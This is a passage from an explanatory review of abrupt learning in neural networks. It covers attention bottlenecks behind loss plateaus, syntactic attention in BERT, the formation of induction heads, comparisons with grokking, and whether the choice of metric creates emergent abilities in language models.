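In transformers, a likely bottleneck is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in a sequence draws on other positions. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to take 16 numbers and output the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Each output therefore depends on only one or two input positions.

During the plateau, the network had already learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number, but still got most of the sums wrong. Similar partial solutions appeared on other tasks. In four-digit addition, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which can only be 0 or 1. When it had to reorder a list, it first produced the right items in the wrong order.

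The network also began to repeat its outputs. Repetition was rare at the start of training, but within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs were identical to the next one. The hidden states, the internal vectors from which the network computes its outputs, became nearly parallel at positions that needed different answers. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, reached about 0.95 across all output positions except the first.

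Attention improved before the loss did. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Much of this rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Repetition and the similarity between hidden states also decreased during this period.

To test whether attention was really the bottleneck, they changed it during training:

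- Multiplying attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and kept the peak similarity to about 0.6.
- Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau and kept the hidden states nearly parallel for longer.
- Giving the network the finished attention weights and embeddings from an earlier run, and training only the later layers, removed the plateau.
- Giving it the finished feed-forward layer or the finished embeddings instead left the plateau in place.

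The attention weights were the only finished part of the solution that removed the delay when supplied. Gopalani and Hu don't know why attention takes so long to learn. Softmax, which other researchers had suspected of causing plateaus, can't be the whole reason, because the plateau also appeared with a simplified form of attention that leaves it out. Adding softmax back did make the plateau longer.

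If the network has to find a few relevant positions, longer sequences should make the search harder. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in transformers trained on cellular automata, increasing the context beyond a certain length made the plateau longer.

A loss plateau can also occur when the early layers are learning useful features but the later layers aren't adapting to them, so attention need not be the bottleneck in every network. In experiments from *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), freezing the deeper layers partway through training flattened a falling loss, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. The network's features kept improving in both cases.

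Gopalani and Hu found some of the same signs in language models. They had early versions of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate short answers to 100 benchmark questions. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.4–0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

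This shows that repetition and near-parallel hidden states also occur outside toy tasks. It is much weaker evidence that slow attention causes plateaus in language models, because Gopalani and Hu didn't change the attention in these models. A language model might also repeat line breaks early in training because it has learned little besides which tokens are common.

### Syntax in masked language models

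The best evidence from natural language comes from BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on Wikipedia and books three times, with different random seeds. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

As the loss began to drop, some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, abruptly started to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. Soon afterwards, the model got better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differ in a detail, such as "themselves" or "himself" after a plural subject. Language models that predict the next word show a comparable sudden change when they form induction heads, which copy whatever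 followed the current token earlier in the text.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
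| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong, because a model that scored 67%, when guessing would score 50%, had learned a fair amount of grammar another way. Rewarding syntactic attention also didn't raise the final grammar score, and across 25 separately trained BERT models, models with more of it were no better at grammar. The results do support the narrower claim that syntactic attention normally comes before the jump in grammatical ability and contributes to it.

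When Chen and colleagues used the penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the loss dropped earlier, at about 6,000 steps. They think the model was using a competing strategy, relying on more distant words instead of nearby syntax. If they lifted the penalty before this drop, the syntactic jump came sooner and was larger, although the benefit to the final model faded with longer training. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models, and if they kept it much longer, the jump never came.

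This competition resembles the one between circuits in grokking, but both of BERT's strategies help with new text. Neither is memorisation, and the model doesn't have to overfit before it improves.

To check that the choice of metric hadn't created the jumps, Chen and colleagues replaced the two accuracy scores with continuous measures, the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. The jumps remained, as they did when the researchers plotted progress against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps. The jumps could still depend on the training settings, and Chen and colleagues accept that a better architecture or optimiser might remove them.

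BERT fits the idea of slow hidden progress less well than the small tasks do. Its syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at the same time as the drop in loss, whereas attention in Gopalani and Hu's transformer improved gradually before its loss dropped. Something other than syntactic attention may still have been developing gradually inside BERT.

### What grokking and abrupt learning have in common

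In small networks, both effects involve gradual progress that the usual curves don't show. Barez and colleagues describe how, during grokking on modular addition, the generalising circuit grows throughout the plateau in test performance. In both effects, one component that is slow to learn also seems to hold the network back, and the network improves quickly once that component works.

The strongest evidence for a connection is that sparse parity can produce either a plateau and sudden drop or grokking. When Barak and colleagues trained a network on a large fixed sample, training and test error fell together after the plateau. With a smaller sample and suitable weight decay, the network fitted its training examples first and generalised much later. With too few examples, it never learned the rule. Nanda and Lieberum's account predicts this, because the rule is hard to learn in each case and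 a small training set lets the network memorise the answers first.

However, the network gets little useful signal during the two plateaus for different reasons. With cross-entropy loss, each training example pushes up the score of the right answer by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that answer. If the network has memorised an example, *p* might be 0.999999, so the push is one millionth. If the network is still guessing among 17 answers, each example gives a push of about 0.94, but the pushes from different examples mostly cancel out.

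This difference gives weight decay a special role in grokking. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proposes that learning the underlying structure stops once the training loss is near zero. Weight decay then gradually weakens the memorised solution until the training loss rises slightly and the learning signal returns. The predicted minimum delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as in the *Omnigrok* formula. However, Nanda's and Chou's groups measured gradual progress during the plateau, which is hard to reconcile with a complete stop, and some networks grok without weight decay. Gopalani and Hu's networks, by contrast, had no memorised solution to weaken, and they left their plateau without weight decay.

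### Telling them apart in a new run

Gopalani and Hu distinguish loss plateaus from grokking because grokking needs a fixed dataset, while their networks were trained on an endless supply of new examples. This distinction holds for their experiments but not in general, because the loss can also plateau on a fixed dataset that the network has not fitted.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task in which each input string had *K* possible answers and a short code showed which one was right. The network quickly learned the possible answers but not how to use the code, so its loss plateaued at ln *K*, or about 3.0 for 20 answers. About halfway through the plateau, the code began to affect the network's output. The loss dropped to nearly zero once the network had learned to use the code.

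More data made this plateau longer, whereas it shortens the delay in grokking. According to Sahasrabudhe's fitted formula, doubling the dataset made the plateau about 2.3 times as long. The comparison with grokking isn't entirely fair, because a larger dataset here contained more pairings to learn, while a larger share of an addition table gives more evidence for the same rule. Most of the results also come from single runs, and repeated runs varied a lot.

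The training loss when test performance starts to improve is therefore the most useful thing to check in a new run. The network is showing abrupt learning if the training loss is still high and falls along with the test loss, and it is grokking if the training loss has been near zero for a long time.

A single run can contain both a loss plateau and grokking, for example if a network stalls, then memorises its training set, and only later generalises. Repeating the run with new examples at every step would separate the two delays, because the network would have no fixed training set to memorise. Any plateau that remained would come from the difficulty of learning the task itself.

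## The sudden formation of induction heads in language models

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that copy from earlier text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare this change to ice melting. They saw it in every transformer they trained with more than one layer, including one with 13 billion parameters.

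### Finding a match and copying what followed

Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later the word "Ada" again, and that each word is one token. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Lovelace":

1. A previous-token head adds information to each position about the token before it. The position of "Lovelace" now carries the mark "preceded by Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

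The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice. The circuit normally needs two layers because a single attention head compares only the current token with each earlier one. If the current token is "Ada", the head could compare it with an earlier "Lovelace", but the word "Lovelace" alone doesn't show that "Ada" came before it.

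In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4. Since loss is a logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

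### A bump in the loss curve

In-context learning improved and induction heads formed in the same narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. The training loss also fell faster during this window than just before or after it, which left a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

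After the window, the difference stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. Larger models still predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The change is sudden in training, but it is not an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues, because even two-layer models go through it.

The similar timing across sizes is less striking than it looks, because most of these models saw the same text in the same order. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on how much text a model sees per update, and not on its size. With *B* sequences per batch and *C* tokens per sequence, induction heads start to form after about

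e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62)

updates. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23%, but the model needs 55% more text, because each update uses twice as much. The formula worked for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The formula doesn't fit every setup exactly. Olsson's small models had contexts of 8,192 tokens and saw about a million tokens per update, for which it gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well short of the 1 to 3 billion observed. Part of the gap may come from the models' learning rate, which rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

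Induction heads also need text that repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text in which a tenth of the tokens repeated an earlier one. Induction heads formed when the repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not at 20% or less.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

The formation of induction heads and the sudden improvement in in-context learning, which happen together, may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would produce induction heads along with other ways of using context.

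To get better evidence, they made induction easier. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing the current token with each position's key, a vector that normally describes the token there. In their "smeared-key" models, the key at position *j* becomes a mixture:

*σ k*ⱼ + (1 − *σ*) *k*ⱼ₋₁.

The model learns the value of *σ*, which lies between 0 and 1. The key for "Lovelace" can now include information about "Ada", so one layer is enough to form an induction head. With this modification, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

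Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning too, but interactions between the two kinds of layer make it harder to say how much these heads contribute. The researchers did not run these experiments on the large models and had only about 15 snapshots from each of those training runs, so the evidence there is correlational.

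Barez and colleagues note that removing a head from a finished model can show that the model depends on the head, but not that the head's formation created the ability. This matters because the heads that make up the circuit change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either then or at the end of training were in it at both times.

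In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models. Removing these examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating them sped up their formation. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads. This is good evidence that the two are linked, but the influential examples were highly repetitive text such as XML and LaTeX, which might also teach a model other ways to use context.

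The term "in-context learning" often refers instead to performing a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples illustrate. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. But many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, so the early jump may help a model learn to use examples later, even though copying is not the main mechanism in the end.

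### Why the circuit forms suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the jump in two-layer transformers on a task that requires copying. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching character and copy its label. There were five possible labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a long time, and then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

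To find the cause of the delay, they "clamped" parts of the circuit, which means holding a part's computation at its correct form throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They identified three interacting parts:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The second layer matches the current character to the right position.
- The second layer copies the label found there to the output.

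With the first two parts clamped, the network learned to copy labels smoothly, with no plateau. With the first and third clamped, it learned to match almost as smoothly. With only the first clamped, a jump remained, but it took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The plateau and jump seem to come from the parts having to develop together.

As on sparse parity, each part gets a strong learning signal only once the others work. A toy model shows how much clamping helps. Suppose the circuit's output is the product *abc* of three adjustable numbers, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then increases *a* at the rate

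*bc*(1 − *abc*).

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, and the output takes 9.1 units of time to reach half its target. If *b* and *c* are instead fixed at 1, *a* starts growing at a rate of 0.9, and the output reaches half its target after 0.6 units.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a minimal model with 19 adjustable quantities. Three of these, which together make up an induction head, drove the fall in loss. Training only those three gave nearly the same dynamics as training all 19.

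The three-part account also explains some changes in timing. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying, and when they used more labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump. It is less clear whether the parts depend on each other as strongly in a language model, because a previous-token head is probably useful there for other things too.

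### A simpler solution that delays the better one

The network may also learn an easier solution first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence came from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

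A good predictor counts what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. If there are *k* symbols, and *c* of the *N* earlier successors of the current symbol were B, it gives B a probability of

(*c* + 1) / (*N* + *k*).

For example, if there are three symbols and B has followed the current symbol nine times out of 12, the predicted probability of B is 10/15, or 67%. A simpler predictor ignores the current symbol and uses overall frequencies. If B makes up 30% of the sequence, it gives B a probability of about 30%.

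The transformers started with uniform guesses and quickly learned to use the overall frequencies. Their loss then barely improved for a long time, until it dropped again as induction heads formed and the transformers began to use the current symbol. The loss of one-layer transformers never dropped a second time.

To test whether the simpler solution delayed the better one, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains where overall frequencies gave no useful information. These transformers learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the simpler solution does cause a delay, although changing the chains may also have made the task easier in other ways.

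Their analysis of a simplified model offers a reason. Early in training, the second layer begins to learn the correct matching, but the first layer shifts towards the current token instead of the previous one. Together, the two layers in effect count overall frequencies at this stage. The first layer gets a useful signal only after the second has partly learned the matching, which fits the finding that the parts of the circuit depend on each other.

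### Several circuits in succession

Copying solves a problem only if the answer is already in the prompt. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a problem where the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer. The same items had different labels in each of three tasks, and the network had to infer the task from four labelled examples, then label a new item.

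Accuracy rose in three steps, each with its own circuit:

| Phase | What the circuit uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the new item | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item and the labels in the examples | About 75% |
| 3 | The new item and the pairing of items with labels | 100% |

Labels can help even without their items. Suppose there are only two tasks, every item in a task has its own label, and no item appears twice in a prompt. The new item then has two possible labels, one for each task. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be right. With *K* items and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network must guess. Expected accuracy is 79% for eight items but only 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the second circuit matched these predictions closely. With many items, the second phase brings so little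 benefit that training can go straight from the first to the third.

When the network had two attention heads per layer instead of one, the steps in accuracy largely disappeared. One head kept a circuit like the first while the other changed to one like the third. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth accuracy curve doesn't show that a network's circuits developed smoothly. The reverse happened in sparse parity, where gradual changes inside the network produced a sudden change in performance.

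### Induction heads and grokking compared

Olsson and colleagues consider grokking the closest analogue among previously reported jumps, because it too happens during training. The two are similar in what the network ends up with, but differ in how it gets there:

| | Induction heads in language models | Grokking on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Final solution | A copying rule for any tokens | An addition rule for any two numbers |
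| Loss that falls late | Training and test loss together | Test loss; training loss is already near zero |
| Training data | Text the model largely sees once | A small table it sees thousands of times |
| Earlier solution | Frequencies of tokens and token pairs | Memorised answers |
| Does the earlier solution work on new examples? | Partly | No |

Training on new text isn't the only reason for these differences. Singh and colleagues used a fixed set of 78,400 training sequences, which their network must have seen repeatedly over hundreds of thousands of steps. The network still didn't memorise them first, as its training loss stayed high until induction heads formed. It then also handled unseen characters and new combinations of labels. Judged by its training loss, the network learned abruptly rather than by grokking.

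The earlier solutions also delay the later ones in different ways. Memorisation in grokking leaves little training error to correct, whereas using overall frequencies in the Markov-chain task leaves plenty but draws the first layer towards the wrong token. So although a simple solution comes first in both cases, the resemblance is fairly loose.

The interaction between parts is a better candidate for a shared cause. If each part of an addition circuit also helps little until the others work, that would explain why the circuit develops slowly and then improves performance quickly, but not why the network memorises first. Clamping parts of an addition circuit during training, as Singh and colleagues did for induction heads, would directly test whether the parts depend on each other in this way.

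Language models also differ from the toy tasks and grokking in that their loss is already falling before the jump, because they are learning many other things. Induction heads have a visible effect on the overall loss only because repeated text is so common. Olsson and colleagues point out that an ability such as arithmetic would barely change that loss, even if the model acquired it abruptly.

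## How the choice of metric can create emergent abilities

The jumps that researchers call emergent abilities can depend on how they grade the models' answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps appear because the usual metrics make smooth improvement look sudden.

People who call an ability emergent may be making any of three claims:

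- The jump is sharp rather than gradual.
- Nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models.
- Something changed inside the larger models, such as the formation of a new mechanism.

Any of these can be true without the others. Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence by the first two and then argue against the third as well.

### From a smooth loss to a steep curve

Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*,

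loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*,

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. Because loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token also rises smoothly:

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*).

The next premise concerns the metric. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token in the answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent,

exact-match accuracy ≈ *p*^*L* = exp(−*L* (*N*/*c*)^*α*).

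Token edit distance instead counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in proportion as *p* rises. For a five-token answer, the two metrics give:

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
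| 0.6 | 0.51 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

As the probability of getting each token right increases from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token probability of 0.3 gets about one answer in 400 right, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Large gaps between model sizes exaggerate it too. With an exponent of −0.78, which roughly fits GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% over about a 50-fold increase in size. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so much of the rise could fall between two neighbouring points on the graph.

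In the formula, increasing *L* has the same effect as increasing *c*, so a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve towards larger models on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. With the same exponent, a model must be about eight times as large to reach the same accuracy on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer. Exact-match scoring therefore creates an apparent jump mainly by placing more of the tested models on the flat part of the curve.

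Multiple-choice questions are usually graded by giving full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with the logarithm of model size, but a pass mark turns that rise into a jump from 0 to 1.

### Evidence from language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they regraded the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts, although the researchers acknowledge that errors aren't independent.

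Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, read these plots differently. They find the edit-distance curves irregular, and they object that the plots with extra test questions use a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They are right that the jump is large, but the formula also predicts a steep rise in accuracy. The extra questions matter because they show that the small models score above zero, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

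More evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In hand-annotated results, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade together accounted for more than 92% of these abilities. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If they also produced 92% of all its scores, the figure would not link emergence to them in particular. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this problem by noting that the benchmark often grades the same task in several ways.

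They also used an automatic emergence score. Apart from its sign, it is

(highest performance − lowest performance) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes).

By this measure, at most five of the 39 metrics showed emergence. Berti and colleagues argue that a cut-off of 100 is too strict, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues name no cut-off in their text, and the hand annotations, which don't use the score, give a similar count. But the score does have a weakness, because it mostly measures how flat the curve is before the jump, and hardly how big the jump is. Four models scoring 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90% would get 850.

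When Schaeffer and colleagues graded LaMDA with the Brier score instead of the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower scores are better.

Finally, they created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. In one experiment, small networks compressed and reconstructed images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. In another, transformers classified handwritten characters, and a jump appeared when the metric required every character in a sequence to be right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

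"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" makes a weaker claim in its final version than in its May 2023 preprint. The preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the final version calls it "possibly responsible for some" of those claimed. Both versions leave open that language models could have genuine emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

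The best-known counter-evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss (the average loss on that text) instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

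Performance improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. These four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

Du and colleagues regraded MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only up to the level of guessing. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be correct, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's predictions depend on the question, so the improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 reflects only a reduction in overconfidence.

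They apply the same reasoning to LaMDA. They suspect that its published Brier scores are averages over the answer options. If so, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks shown. The smooth curves may therefore show smaller models becoming better calibrated at guessing, with the ability itself appearing only in the largest model.

The best reply is that Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2. A flat average can also hide large changes. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both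 were rising.

One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, but gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the "doesn't", so something they had learned about the question made their answers worse. Wu and Lo compare the curve for easy questions to double descent, but they support the comparison only with a similar shape and a general argument about overfitting.

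But their results also support Du's main point. Under a continuous metric, the sharp rise in average performance remained on MMLU and arithmetic, and disappeared only on a set of Persian questions. Barez and colleagues also conclude in their survey that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

Berti and colleagues list four more tasks with jumps under metrics that give partial credit: modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, French–English translation and phonetic transcription. The translation result is weaker evidence than it looks because its metric, BLEU, is far from linear. BLEU measures the fraction of sequences of one, two, three and four words that match a reference translation, and takes the geometric mean of the four fractions. If each word is independently right with probability *p*, the result is roughly *p*^2.5. A perfect three-word translation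 can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. BLEU's nonlinearity doesn't explain the jumps in the other three tasks.

By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed larger collections of models and found no sharp jump on any benchmark. The analysis covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. However, pooling many model families could smooth out jumps that occur at a different size in each family.

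### Whether smaller models give a warning

A steep curve can still be predictable. Taking logarithms of the exact-match formula twice gives

log(−log accuracy) = log *L* + *α* log(*N*/*c*),

which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition as a striking case of emergence, with accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A straight line through the first two accuracies, against the logarithm of size, predicts only about 32% for the largest model. The double-logarithm formula predicts 72%, which is much closer to the truth. Two points make a fragile forecast, and rounding in the 1% figure alone could move it anywhere between about 63% and 81%. But the jump looks far less mysterious on the right scale.

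*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) uses the same relationship with more precise measurements. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers repeatedly, so it can detect success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models. The double-logarithm plot was almost straight, and a forecast for code generation came within 0.05% of the measured value. On several other tasks, performance improved smoothly but faster than the straight line predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low.

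Performance on multiple-choice questions is harder to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the log probability of the correct option correlated above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the available options, this held for 40%.

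To predict a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, we have to predict how probability moves among the wrong options as well as how much the correct option gets. A model that assigns 40% probability to the correct option answers correctly if each of three wrong options has 20%, but incorrectly if one of them has 60%. Switching to the Brier score doesn't recover the lost predictability, which is an important qualification to the 2023 argument that continuous metrics make improvement predictable.

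Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to performance on easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the later rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve. However, they chose the type of curve for each group after observing how the groups behaved, so this wasn't a blind test.

Du's result allows a different kind of forecast. Since scaling laws predict pre-training loss, anyone who knows that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 can estimate how large a model must be to have it. But someone must first observe the threshold in a model that has crossed it, and that threshold applies only to models trained on similar text, split into tokens the same way.

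Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and others for predicting a jump before it happens. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, the researchers could predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Some jumps therefore surprised people partly because they hadn't made the measurements that would have predicted them.

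### What partial credit leaves out

Even a smooth and predictable metric may measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is one token and a model answers 2724, the token edit distance is only 1, which counts as nearly right. But the answer is off by 7,000 and would be useless to anyone who needed the sum.

The problem goes beyond the size of the error. Consider three models that each average one wrong token per five-token answer:

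- One makes independent errors and gets 33% of answers entirely right.
- One gets 80% of answers entirely right and every token wrong in the rest.
- One gets exactly one token wrong every time, so it never produces a correct answer.

All three patterns of errors have the same average edit distance when wrong tokens are simple substitutions. If a smaller model produced the third pattern and a larger model produced the second, exact-match accuracy would jump from 0% to 80% while average edit distance stayed the same. The jump would reflect a real change in the outputs that the smoother metric would not detect.

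Loss on the correct answer has a similar weakness. Du and colleagues point out that a model can raise the probability of the correct and incorrect options together. It may do this when it has learned only what an answer should look like. If each of four options goes from 1% to 20%, the loss on the correct one falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but the model is still guessing.

The best approach is to keep exact match as the measure of success and use enough samples to detect small success rates, as PassUntil does. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that the right metric depends on what people want from a model. They recommend continuous or linear metrics for forecasting, and more test data for anyone who prefers a strict metric. Partial-credit scores can then give early warning of an ability, while exact match still measures the ability itself.

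### Changes inside the model

Regrading a model's outputs with a different metric can't show whether something changed inside the model, because it changes only the scores. The same answers could come from a new mechanism or from gradual improvement to an old one.

Average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns individual skills abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe the quantisation model of scaling, in which a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly. Some skills are useful in far more of the training text than others, so the model learns them at different points and the average loss still falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this an interesting possibility. If it is right, their first premise can hold for the training text as a whole but fail for a particular task.

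A jump in a continuous metric is better evidence of an internal change than a jump in accuracy, but it is still indirect. Du and colleagues suggest that their thresholds may be related to grokking, because a model could fully learn one pattern, such as addition, while still fitting its training text poorly overall. They didn't look inside their models to check this.

Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard, taken from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which an ability counts as emergent only if researchers can identify a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to every individual weight. Researchers would have to find a circuit that tracks the ability and show that changing the circuit changes the behaviour. Neither a smooth nor an abrupt performance curve would be enough to determine whether an ability is emergent. Researchers have begun collecting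 this evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

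## Whether the metric critique also explains away grokking

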